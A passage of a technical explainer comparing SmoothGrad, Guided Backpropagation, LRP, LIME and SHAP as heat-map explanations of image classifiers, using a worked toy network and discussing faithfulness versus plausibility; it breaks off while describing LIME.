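# How SmoothGrad, SHAP, LIME, Guided Backpropagation and LRP compare as explanations of image classifiers

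## What a heat map claims about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "wolf", "husky" or "soup bowl". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A network learns its weights by training on labelled pictures. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to separate wolves from huskies, and reading the weights does not reveal it. Post-hoc explanation methods leave the trained classifier unchanged and try to compute which parts of a given picture drove its output. The result is usually a heat map laid over the picture.

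SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME and SHAP are widely used methods of this kind, and they often produce different heat maps for the same image and classifier. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that developers of medical classifiers inspect such maps to find out whether a network responds to disease or to an incidental feature of the images, such as a timestamp that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The disagreement therefore has practical consequences.

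### From class score to heat map

A classifier might label a photograph of a husky standing in snow "wolf". It receives the photograph as a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel, and computes from them one score, or logit, for each class. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results for all classes. Many explanation methods start from the score instead of the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason: the probability of "wolf" can rise merely because the score of another class has dropped.

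Their paper also contains the simplest heat map. It is based on how much the wolf score changes per unit of change in a pixel, when that change is tiny. This ratio is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. If the classifier were linear, with a score S = w·x + b for a picture x, the size of each weight in w would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a particular photograph, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as an image.

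Such a heat map, generally called an attribution map, is an array the size of the picture that gives each pixel or region a score for its part in the classifier's output. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) expresses the map as a function of the classifier, the picture and the class, so the husky photograph has one map for "wolf" and another for "husky". Neither map explains why the classifier chose "wolf" over "husky", since grey fur may raise both scores. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that researchers across the field have not agreed which question a map should answer, and that most tests consider one class at a time.

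The phrase "its part in the output" is also ambiguous. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although only x could have produced the output. Similarly, once an image contains enough snow to determine the classifier's output, a little more or less could make no difference, and a gradient map would then leave the snow dark.

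Sensitivity and contribution can also differ when nothing is saturated. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The forecast is much more sensitive to the second investment, but if 1,000 goes into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 of the total and the second 100. Both measures are correct, so two methods can disagree about a picture without either being wrong.

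### Backwards through the network, or by altering the picture

Ancona and colleagues sort attribution methods by how they obtain their scores. SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and LRP send a signal from the class score back through the network's layers to the pixels, and differ in what happens to the signal on the way. LIME and SHAP, in their general-purpose forms, don't need access to the layers. They make copies of the photograph with the snow, the ears or both greyed out, and work out from the classifier's outputs how much each patch contributed.

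A backward method needs one pass or a modest number of passes through the network, but Ancona and colleagues note that its scores are hard to relate to any actual change in the output. Altering the picture measures that change directly but requires many more runs. The resulting map also depends on how much of the picture is removed at once. When the same group slid grey squares over a photograph, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

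Some versions of SHAP use gradients and others do not, so a result for one version may not hold for another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed both Kernel SHAP, which compares outputs on altered inputs, and Deep SHAP, which passes multipliers backwards from layer to layer. Deep SHAP builds on an older method, DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues showed that the main version of DeepLIFT is a gradient calculation with a modified derivative.

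Comparisons often include three other methods. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value zero gets no credit, however much the score depends on it. Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, it gives x its full credit of 1. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the picture and record where each pattern occurs in "feature maps". According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result shows a coarse region instead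 of pixel detail.

### Two faults that look alike

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf", and the heat map highlights the snow rather than the dog. The classifier may be relying on the snow, perhaps because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, in which case the map is right. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a classifier with this defect in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. But the classifier may instead be relying on the husky's pointed ears and grey coat, which resemble a wolf's, in which case the map is wrong. The label and the heat map are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the classifier relies on the snow, the developer needs photographs of wolves on grass. If it relies on the animal, the developer needs a different explanation method, and perhaps more huskies in the training data.

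Sundararajan and colleagues gave this difficulty as their reason for using axioms instead of experiments. No empirical test they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or from the effects of the unnatural images that some tests create. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) goes further and calls it impossible to tell from an erroneous-looking heat map whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. That seems right for a single map with no other evidence, but it is too strong as a claim about testing in general, since a researcher who controls the training data or the weights can know some of what the network uses before drawing any map.

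*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a correct map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map is distracted if it highlights parts of the image that the explained score does not depend on, and incomplete if it leaves out parts that the score does depend on. If the wolf score depends only on the snow, a map that highlights the snow and the dog's face is distracted. If the score depends on the snow and the ears, a map of the snow alone is incomplete. A map can easily be both. Colouring the whole photograph is a simple way to avoid an incomplete map, but it produces a distracted one unless the score depends on every part of the image.

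A neat heat map may be more likely than an untidy one to leave out regions that the classifier used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a later variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fit tightly around the fingers, whereas the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and some of the area around it. When the experimenters showed the network only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average, and Grad-CAM did better on every measure of faithfulness in the study. The paper concludes that the sharper maps leave out context that the network was using. Some of the drop may have occurred because a mostly blank photograph is an unusual input, but Grad-CAM also did better when the experimenters deleted pixels step by step.

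### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their vocabulary has carried over to images. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For the husky, with a viewer who expects a classifier of animals to use the animal, the combinations are these:

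| What the wolf score depends on | What the map highlights | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | Yes | No |
| Snow | Animal | No | Yes |
| Animal | Animal | Yes | Yes |
| Animal | Snow | No | No |

A viewer can see what a heat map highlights and judge whether it is plausible, but cannot see what the classifier's score depends on, and so cannot judge whether the map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful map as potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a risk prediction about a defendant and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also reject human opinion as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need any. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that an edge detector, which involves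 no classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to the maps of some explanation methods.

An experiment on brain scans suggests that heat maps can become more plausible without becoming consistently more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN to distinguish three kinds of tumour, once in the ordinary way and once with an added incentive to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. With the incentive, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36 per cent of scans instead of 27, and the share of the map's total brightness inside the tumour rose from 11 to 18 per cent. A radiologist would probably prefer the new maps, but the tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. The new network scored better than the old when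 pixels were restored in the map's order (0.78 against 0.73) and worse when they were deleted (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). Both scored 0.57 when whole regions were removed. The differences are about as large as the variation between subsets of patients, and the experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the safest reading is a clear gain in plausibility and no consistent gain in faithfulness. Earlier work had also found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. As in the snow example, a faithful map might therefore have to highlight the background.

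Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means that some input will always reveal a discrepancy between the two. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Why there is usually no ground truth

Judging whether a heat map is right requires ground truth, meaning regions known to matter or not to matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the world, such as which features make an animal a wolf, from ground truth about the model, such as which features change its score. A zoologist can outline the features that distinguish wolves from huskies, but the outline would not show whether a network had learnt to detect snow instead. For real photographs, *How to Evaluate and Refine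 your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined", because it depends on what the network has learnt, which nobody knows in advance.

Comparing a heat map with an outline of the object does not reliably test the map, even when the classifier is sound. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also credited the leaf, which may be good evidence for the butterfly. Training a network on human opinion does not solve the problem either. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, fitted several networks to people's ratings of how authentic an image looked, and found that the VGG networks predicted the ratings mainly by tracking image quality.

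In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network correctly labels a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlights eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions, and the chapter does not determine which.

The husky case can be tested directly by replacing the snow with grass and seeing whether the wolf score drops. Zhou and colleagues grant that such pairs of pictures work when researchers already know which feature to suspect. For almost every dataset they don't know, and the heat map was supposed to help them identify that feature.

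Researchers therefore test heat maps indirectly. One test, used by Adebayo and colleagues, scrambles the classifier's weights and checks that the map changes, since a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learnt. Another, used by Zhou and colleagues, adds an artefact such as a watermark to the images and reassigns the labels so that only the artefact predicts them. Researchers also generate synthetic images in which only a known shape carries information about the class, such as the geometric shapes that *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places on crowded backgrounds. They join photographs of different classes into a grid and measure how much of a map falls in the right cell. However, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports a grid in which one dog did influence the score for another, so credit in the "wrong" cell may have been faithful. Another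 test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures how the classifier's output changes, but the altered images may be unlike any it was trained on. Finally, human judges can assess whether a map is plausible or useful, but their answers cannot establish what the classifier used.

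## How SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and LRP make a heat map

A network with only two inputs is enough to show by hand how the backward signals of SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and LRP differ.

A small example network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which represent the brightness of two pixels. It has two hidden units, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its class score is a − b. Unit a supports the class and unit b counts against it. With the input (2, 1), a is 3, b is 1 and the score is 2.

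Backpropagation starts with a signal of 1 at the score and multiplies it by the weight of each connection on the way back to the inputs, so a receives 1 and b receives −1. A ReLU passes its signal on if the unit was active in the forward pass and otherwise replaces it with zero. Both units were active, so both signals continue. Input x₁ has a weight of 1 to each unit, so it receives 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Input x₂ has a weight of 1 to a and −1 to b, so it receives 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. The gradient is therefore (0, 2).

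While both units are active, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so x₁ cancels out. Changing x₁ from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the score at 2. Unit b switches off only when x₁ falls below x₂. The score is then x₁ + x₂, which depends on x₁.

### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this happens because the gradient changes sharply over tiny distances, as ordinary training does not require smooth derivatives. They gradually added a very small amount of noise to a photograph. The first and last versions looked identical to a person, and the classifier gave the right label throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially. They argued that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than the gradient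 at any one point.

SmoothGrad estimates that average by sampling. It adds random noise to every pixel value, computes the gradient map of the noisy copy, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Software often uses fewer. The tutorial for Zennit, a toolkit for LRP and related methods, uses 20 copies with 10 per cent noise, and the medical-imaging library MONAI defaults to 25 copies with 15 per cent noise.

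With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the toy network's inputs, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5·√2, or about 0.71. It stays positive in 92.1 per cent of the noisy copies, which have the gradient (0, 2). In the other 7.9 per cent, x₂ exceeds x₁, so unit b is off and the gradient is (1, 1). Copies in which unit a switches off are too rare to matter. The long-run average gradient is 0.921·(0, 2) + 0.079·(1, 1), or about (0.08, 1.92). With only 50 copies, about four would have the gradient (1, 1), and the exact number would vary from run to run.

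The small credit for x₁ correctly describes the neighbourhood of the input, but not the input itself, where the gradient for x₁ is 0. More generally, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that SmoothGrad's plain average is the exact gradient of another model, whose score at each point is the original score averaged over the surrounding noise. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), cites Seo and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. Both statements can be true, because the averaged model's gradient at (2, 1) is (0.08, 1.92), while the classifier's is still (0, 2).

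This relation no longer holds if the user removes the signs before averaging. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, while at a second pixel it is always 0.5. The plain average gives the first pixel 0 and the second 0.5. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 and 0.5, and averaging the squares gives 1 and 0.25, so the unstable pixel now ranks above the stable one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the plain average, so it also gives higher scores to pixels whose gradient fluctuates. VarGrad, a variant by Adebayo and colleagues, uses the variance alone. In the toy network no gradient is negative, so absolute values change nothing, but squares give (0.08, 3.76) and double x₂'s lead.

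Discarding the signs of gradients can be reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are evidence of a ball. They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and signs more useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Zennit's tutorial takes absolute values after averaging, so the average itself can still be interpreted as the gradient of a blurred model. MONAI has a "magnitude" option that is on by default. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "SmoothGrad" alone which calculation a study used.

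The noise that SmoothGrad adds also pushes some pixel values below black or above white, outside the range of any real photograph. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 20 per cent noise and 50 copies of each. Almost every map used some out-of-range values, in a proportion of up to 12.62 per cent, and the paper argues that these values add noise to the map.

### Guided Backpropagation: blocking negative signals

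In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a CNN without pooling layers, which in most CNNs of the time kept only the strongest response in each small area. They wanted to see what the network's units had learnt to detect, more than to explain its classifications. An existing technique, the deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus, relied on the positions of the strongest responses, recorded during pooling, and it failed to produce recognisable structure from the new network's higher layers.

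Their solution changes one step of backpropagation. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a ReLU whose forward input was negative. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in either case:

| Forward input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient passes down | Deconvnet passes down | Guided Backpropagation passes down |
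|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Positive | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Negative | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals because they belong to units that lower the activation under study, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to show only what raises it. They acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient and called it an "imputed" version. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel can appear in the heat map only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every derivative positive.

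In the toy network, the backward pass starts as before, with a signal of 1 for unit a and −1 for unit b. Both units are active, but b's signal is negative, so Guided Backpropagation sets it to zero. Only a's signal of 1 continues. Since a has a weight of 1 to each input, the map is (1, 1).

Both numbers are wrong as measures of sensitivity because Guided Backpropagation, which is designed to ignore evidence against the class, discards the negative signal at b. Unit b lowers the score, so input x₂ raises the score both by increasing a and by reducing b. The second effect is evidence for the class, but it passes through two negative weights, so Guided Backpropagation discards it and gives x₂ 1 instead of 2. Input x₁ increases both a and b, and the effects cancel. Without the signal through b, only x₁'s effect through a remains, so x₁ gets 1 instead of 0.

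### LRP: sharing out the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its score, and LRP passes that relevance down layer by layer until it has all reached the pixels. The pixel scores should therefore add up to the network's output, a principle that Samek, Arras and colleagues call conservation in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class, and negative relevance marks evidence against it. In a classifier of urban scenes, for example, cars and buildings should receive positive relevance and trees negative relevance. In practice the sum is only approximate, partly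 because biases, the constant terms that networks add at each layer, absorb some of the relevance.

The propagation rule determines how a unit divides its relevance. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of lower unit i to upper unit j, meaning its activation times the weight between them, and let zⱼ be the sum of all contributions to j. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides j's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

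Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the toy network, the output has relevance 2. Unit a contributed 3 to the output and unit b contributed −1, for a total of 2, so a receives relevance (3/2)·2 = 3 and b receives (−1/2)·2 = −1. Input x₁ contributed 2 to a and x₂ contributed 1, so a passes its relevance of 3 down as 2 and 1. Input x₁ contributed 2 to b and x₂ contributed −1, for a total of 1, so b passes its relevance of −1 down as −2 and 1. Input x₁ ends with relevance 2 − 2 = 0 and x₂ with 1 + 1 = 2.

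Gradient times input gives the same map, since (0·2, 2·1) = (0, 2). We can see why by dividing each unit's relevance by its activation and calling the quotient s. At the output, s is 1 because the relevance equals the score. For an active unit, zⱼ equals the activation, so the basic rule becomes Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ. Dividing by xᵢ gives sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, which is the formula backpropagation uses to pass a gradient down. Inactive units contribute nothing under either method. Each pixel's s is therefore its gradient, and its relevance is the gradient times the pixel's value. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) state in *When Explanations Lie* that this requires a network with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, and the basic rule must apply throughout.

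Because of this equivalence, basic LRP has the weaknesses of the gradient. Derivatives in deep networks fluctuate so much that they resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering, so using the basic LRP rule in every layer produces noisy maps. Most later rules are attempts to avoid this noise. In the table, a raised plus or minus means that only the positive or only the negative values count.

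| Rule | Share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i | Usual place in a CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | Layers nearest the output |
| Epsilon | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) | Fully connected layers near the output |
| Gamma | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | Convolutional layers |
| Alpha-beta | α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻, with α − β = 1 | Convolutional layers |
| z-plus (α = 1, β = 0) | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | Convolutional layers |
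| Flat | The same share for every input to j | Layers nearest the pixels |

The epsilon rule slightly enlarges the denominator. When a unit's inputs nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the basic rule can produce huge positive and negative shares. The added ε limits these shares but also absorbs some relevance, which never reaches the pixels. With ε = 0.1 in both layers, the toy map is (0.11, 1.79). About 0.1 of the original 2 is lost, and the shares at x₁ no longer cancel completely.

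The gamma rule increases the positive weights before dividing. At γ = 0 it is the same as the basic rule. At γ = 1 the toy map is (1.07, 0.93), and as γ grows without limit the map approaches (1.33, 0.67), which is the map of the z-plus rule. The map sums to 2 for every γ, but most of the credit moves from x₂ to x₁ as γ increases.

The z-plus rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. At the output of the toy network, only unit a contributed positively, so it gets the full relevance of 2 and b gets none. Unit a received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so x₁ gets two thirds of the relevance, or 1.33, and x₂ gets one third, or 0.67. As in Guided Backpropagation, the result leaves out the effect of x₂ on the score through b.

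The general alpha-beta rule keeps negative contributions but treats them separately from positive ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, unit a receives 4 and b receives −2, compared with 3 and −1 under the basic rule. Unit a has no negative inputs, so the second fraction in the formula would then be zero divided by zero, and a program needs a convention for this case. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, which only changes the sign of β. They also warn that the rule assumes positive activations. When a class score is negative, every relevance in the map may have the wrong sign.

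### Different rules for different layers

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the mixture of rules, called a composite, that later became usual. It uses the epsilon or basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule with α of 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and the flat rule or a special pixel rule at the input. According to Samek and colleagues, the rules differ because the fully connected layers near the output are simple enough for a rule that follows the function closely, whereas in a deep stack of convolutional layers it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hurt. In the convolutional layers they therefore prefer to credit groups of pixels and favour positive contributions.

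The first layer needs a separate rule because pixel values aren't activations. Under the basic rule, a black pixel stored as zero can't receive relevance. The pixel rule, called z^B, assigns relevance based on how far a pixel's value lies above the lowest possible value if its weight is positive, or below the highest if its weight is negative. A black pixel can then receive relevance, for example as evidence for a black ball.

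On the toy network, LRP can also apply the basic rule in the upper layer and the z-plus rule in the lower layer. The basic rule again gives 3 to a and −1 to b. The z-plus rule then splits a's 3 into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and gives all of b's −1 to x₁ because x₁ is b's only positive input. The resulting map is (1, 1), the third different result from LRP for the same score.

Samek and colleagues defend the rules with a theory called deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slope at a nearby reference point. A good reference point is hard to find for a whole network, so the theory expands one unit at a time. An active ReLU unit is a linear function, so the approximation is exact. Most of the rules correspond to different choices of reference point. The basic rule uses the origin, which is usually far from the real activations, while the epsilon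 and gamma rules use points closer to them. The theory makes the formulas less arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which reference point is right. It also treats each unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, which is only approximately true below the top layer.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite on VGG-16, a CNN with 16 layers, and on an older network, using photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box of the explained class, and this fraction was higher for the composite than for uniform rules. The test assumes that the networks relied on the objects. To check this, they covered either the object or the background with average colours, and covering the object lowered the score more. This makes the assumption plausible on average but does not show that the background was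 irrelevant.

LRP's many rules are a disadvantage. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that assigning rules to layers makes LRP more complicated to implement. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that good localisation depends on choosing the rules and their parameters carefully. The attention layers of vision transformers need further rules. Samek and colleagues suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to set, but they add that its maps tend to be too unselective on a typical image CNN. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the epsilon rule works well for language, while convolutional layers do better with alpha-beta or gamma, so a rule that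 works well in one field may be a poor default in another.

### One score, several maps

| Method on the toy network | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.92 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1.33 | 0.67 |

A small change in x₁ leaves the score unchanged, but Guided Backpropagation and z-plus LRP both give x₁ substantial credit, so their maps are misleading about how small changes affect the score.

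Guided Backpropagation and z-plus also rank the inputs wrongly if we set each input to zero instead of changing it slightly, a test that a defender of the two methods might prefer. Setting x₁ to zero turns b off and reduces a to 1, so the score drops from 2 to 1. x₁ therefore does matter, and the maps that give it nothing are incomplete by this test. But setting x₂ to zero makes a and b both equal to 2 and reduces the score to 0, so x₂ matters more under either test. Guided Backpropagation ranks the two inputs equally, and z-plus ranks x₁ first. z-plus does correctly describe where the support for the class came from, since two thirds of unit a's activation was due to x₁. Conservation can't be used to choose between the basic and z-plus maps, because both add up to 2.

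The toy network also suggests why Guided Backpropagation may respond weakly to the choice of class. Suppose a second class has the score 2a − b, which is 5 at the same input. Its gradient is (1, 3), visibly different from the first class's (0, 2). Guided Backpropagation gives (2, 2), and z-plus LRP gives (3.33, 1.67). Most software rescales maps to the same brightness before drawing them, and after rescaling, each of these two methods gives the same map for both classes. The same holds for any negative weight on b. In a real network with many units, two classes rarely have positive weights on exactly the same ones, so their maps need not match exactly. Sixt and colleagues nevertheless found that Guided Backpropagation and most versions of LRP are largely insensitive to a network's later layers.

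### What Smilkov and colleagues saw in 200 photographs

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they compared SmoothGrad by eye with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They did not include LRP, LIME or SHAP. Using Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, they inspected maps for a random sample of 200 photographs. They looked for visual coherence, meaning highlights on the object and not on the background.

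SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps, but it was prone to failure, especially on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad brought its largest improvement. SmoothGrad would therefore suit a collection with many plain backgrounds, while Guided Backpropagation might suit one with busy scenes. Smilkov and colleagues could not explain the difference, though they speculated that noise may affect the gradient differently in different textures.

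They also tested whether each method could distinguish between classes, using pictures that contained at least two objects the network could recognise, such as a cat and a dog. For each method they computed one map per class, scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other, so identical maps would leave a blank image. SmoothGrad separated the objects best in these examples and Guided Backpropagation worst, and they left the reason as an open question. Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw the same weakness in a different network, VGG-16, with a picture of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. Guided Backpropagation, uniform basic LRP and uniform z-plus LRP highlighted much the same areas for both animals, while the composite versions of LRP distinguished between them.

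The finding on class discrimination is the more informative of the two, because a method that returns nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" has a problem unless the two scores depend on the same pixels. Visual coherence makes a map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the network. SmoothGrad's inventors were also judging their own method, without counts or independent raters.

### Why a clean map need not be faithful

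These maps look clean largely because averaging 50 independent fluctuations shrinks them about sevenfold, whether or not they were meaningful. Smilkov and colleagues accept that scattered, random-looking pixels may be central to how a network decides, in which case SmoothGrad removes part of the explanation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps, still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limitations of the method.

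Guided Backpropagation makes sharp maps by deleting negative signals. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that these maps contain many more zeros than the gradient does. The zeros appear dark, which makes the remaining lines stand out, but a pixel can be dark either because it had no influence on the output or because its influence ran through a negative signal, as half of x₂'s influence did in the toy network.

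Methods that multiply by the pixel values, including gradient times input and therefore basic LRP, can also copy edges from the photograph onto the map. Smilkov and colleagues note that a border between black and white may appear as an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Display settings also affect how the map looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map may look almost entirely black unless these values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile.

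With LRP, the user can choose the level of detail. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explained the "tiger cat" score of the same photograph three times, applying the flat rule to no layers, to the three lowest convolutional layers, and to all convolutional and pooling layers. The highlighted area changed from the pattern of the fur to a broad patch over the cat. The network and its score were the same each time, so the fine texture in the first map does not by itself show that the classifier relied on the fur. Samek and colleagues recommend searching through combinations of rules when an objective measure of explanation quality is available. Without one, a user who adjusts the rules until the map looks right is choosing it because it looks plausible.

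## How LIME and SHAP make a heat map

LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP work from altered copies of a picture, so they need something to stand in for each missing part. This is the baseline, or fill. With a baseline of zero, the toy network with input (2, 1) has only four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | Unit a | Unit b | Score a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | Off (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On (2) | Off (0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
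| Off (0) | On (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On (2) | On (1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Switching x₁ off lowers the score although its gradient is 0, so a map that credits x₁ measures something different from the gradient and isn't clearly wrong. The table doesn't determine how much credit x₁ should get, because x₁ adds 1 to the score when x₂ is on and nothing when x₂ is off. LIME and SHAP average these two effects in different ways.

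### LIME: a linear model of altered photographs

LIME first cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings. An algorithm called quickshift groups the pixels by colour and position, which gave about 60 superpixels for a typical photograph in the paper's experiments. LIME then makes 1,000 altered copies of the photograph. In each copy, each superpixel has a 50% chance of being filled with its own average colour. The original version by Ribeiro and colleagues used grey instead.

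The classifier processes every copy, and LIME records its output for the class in question. Ribeiro and colleagues recorded the probability, while some later implementations record the logit. LIME then fits a linear model,

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d·z_d

where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is on and 0 if it is off. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error over all copies:

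Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

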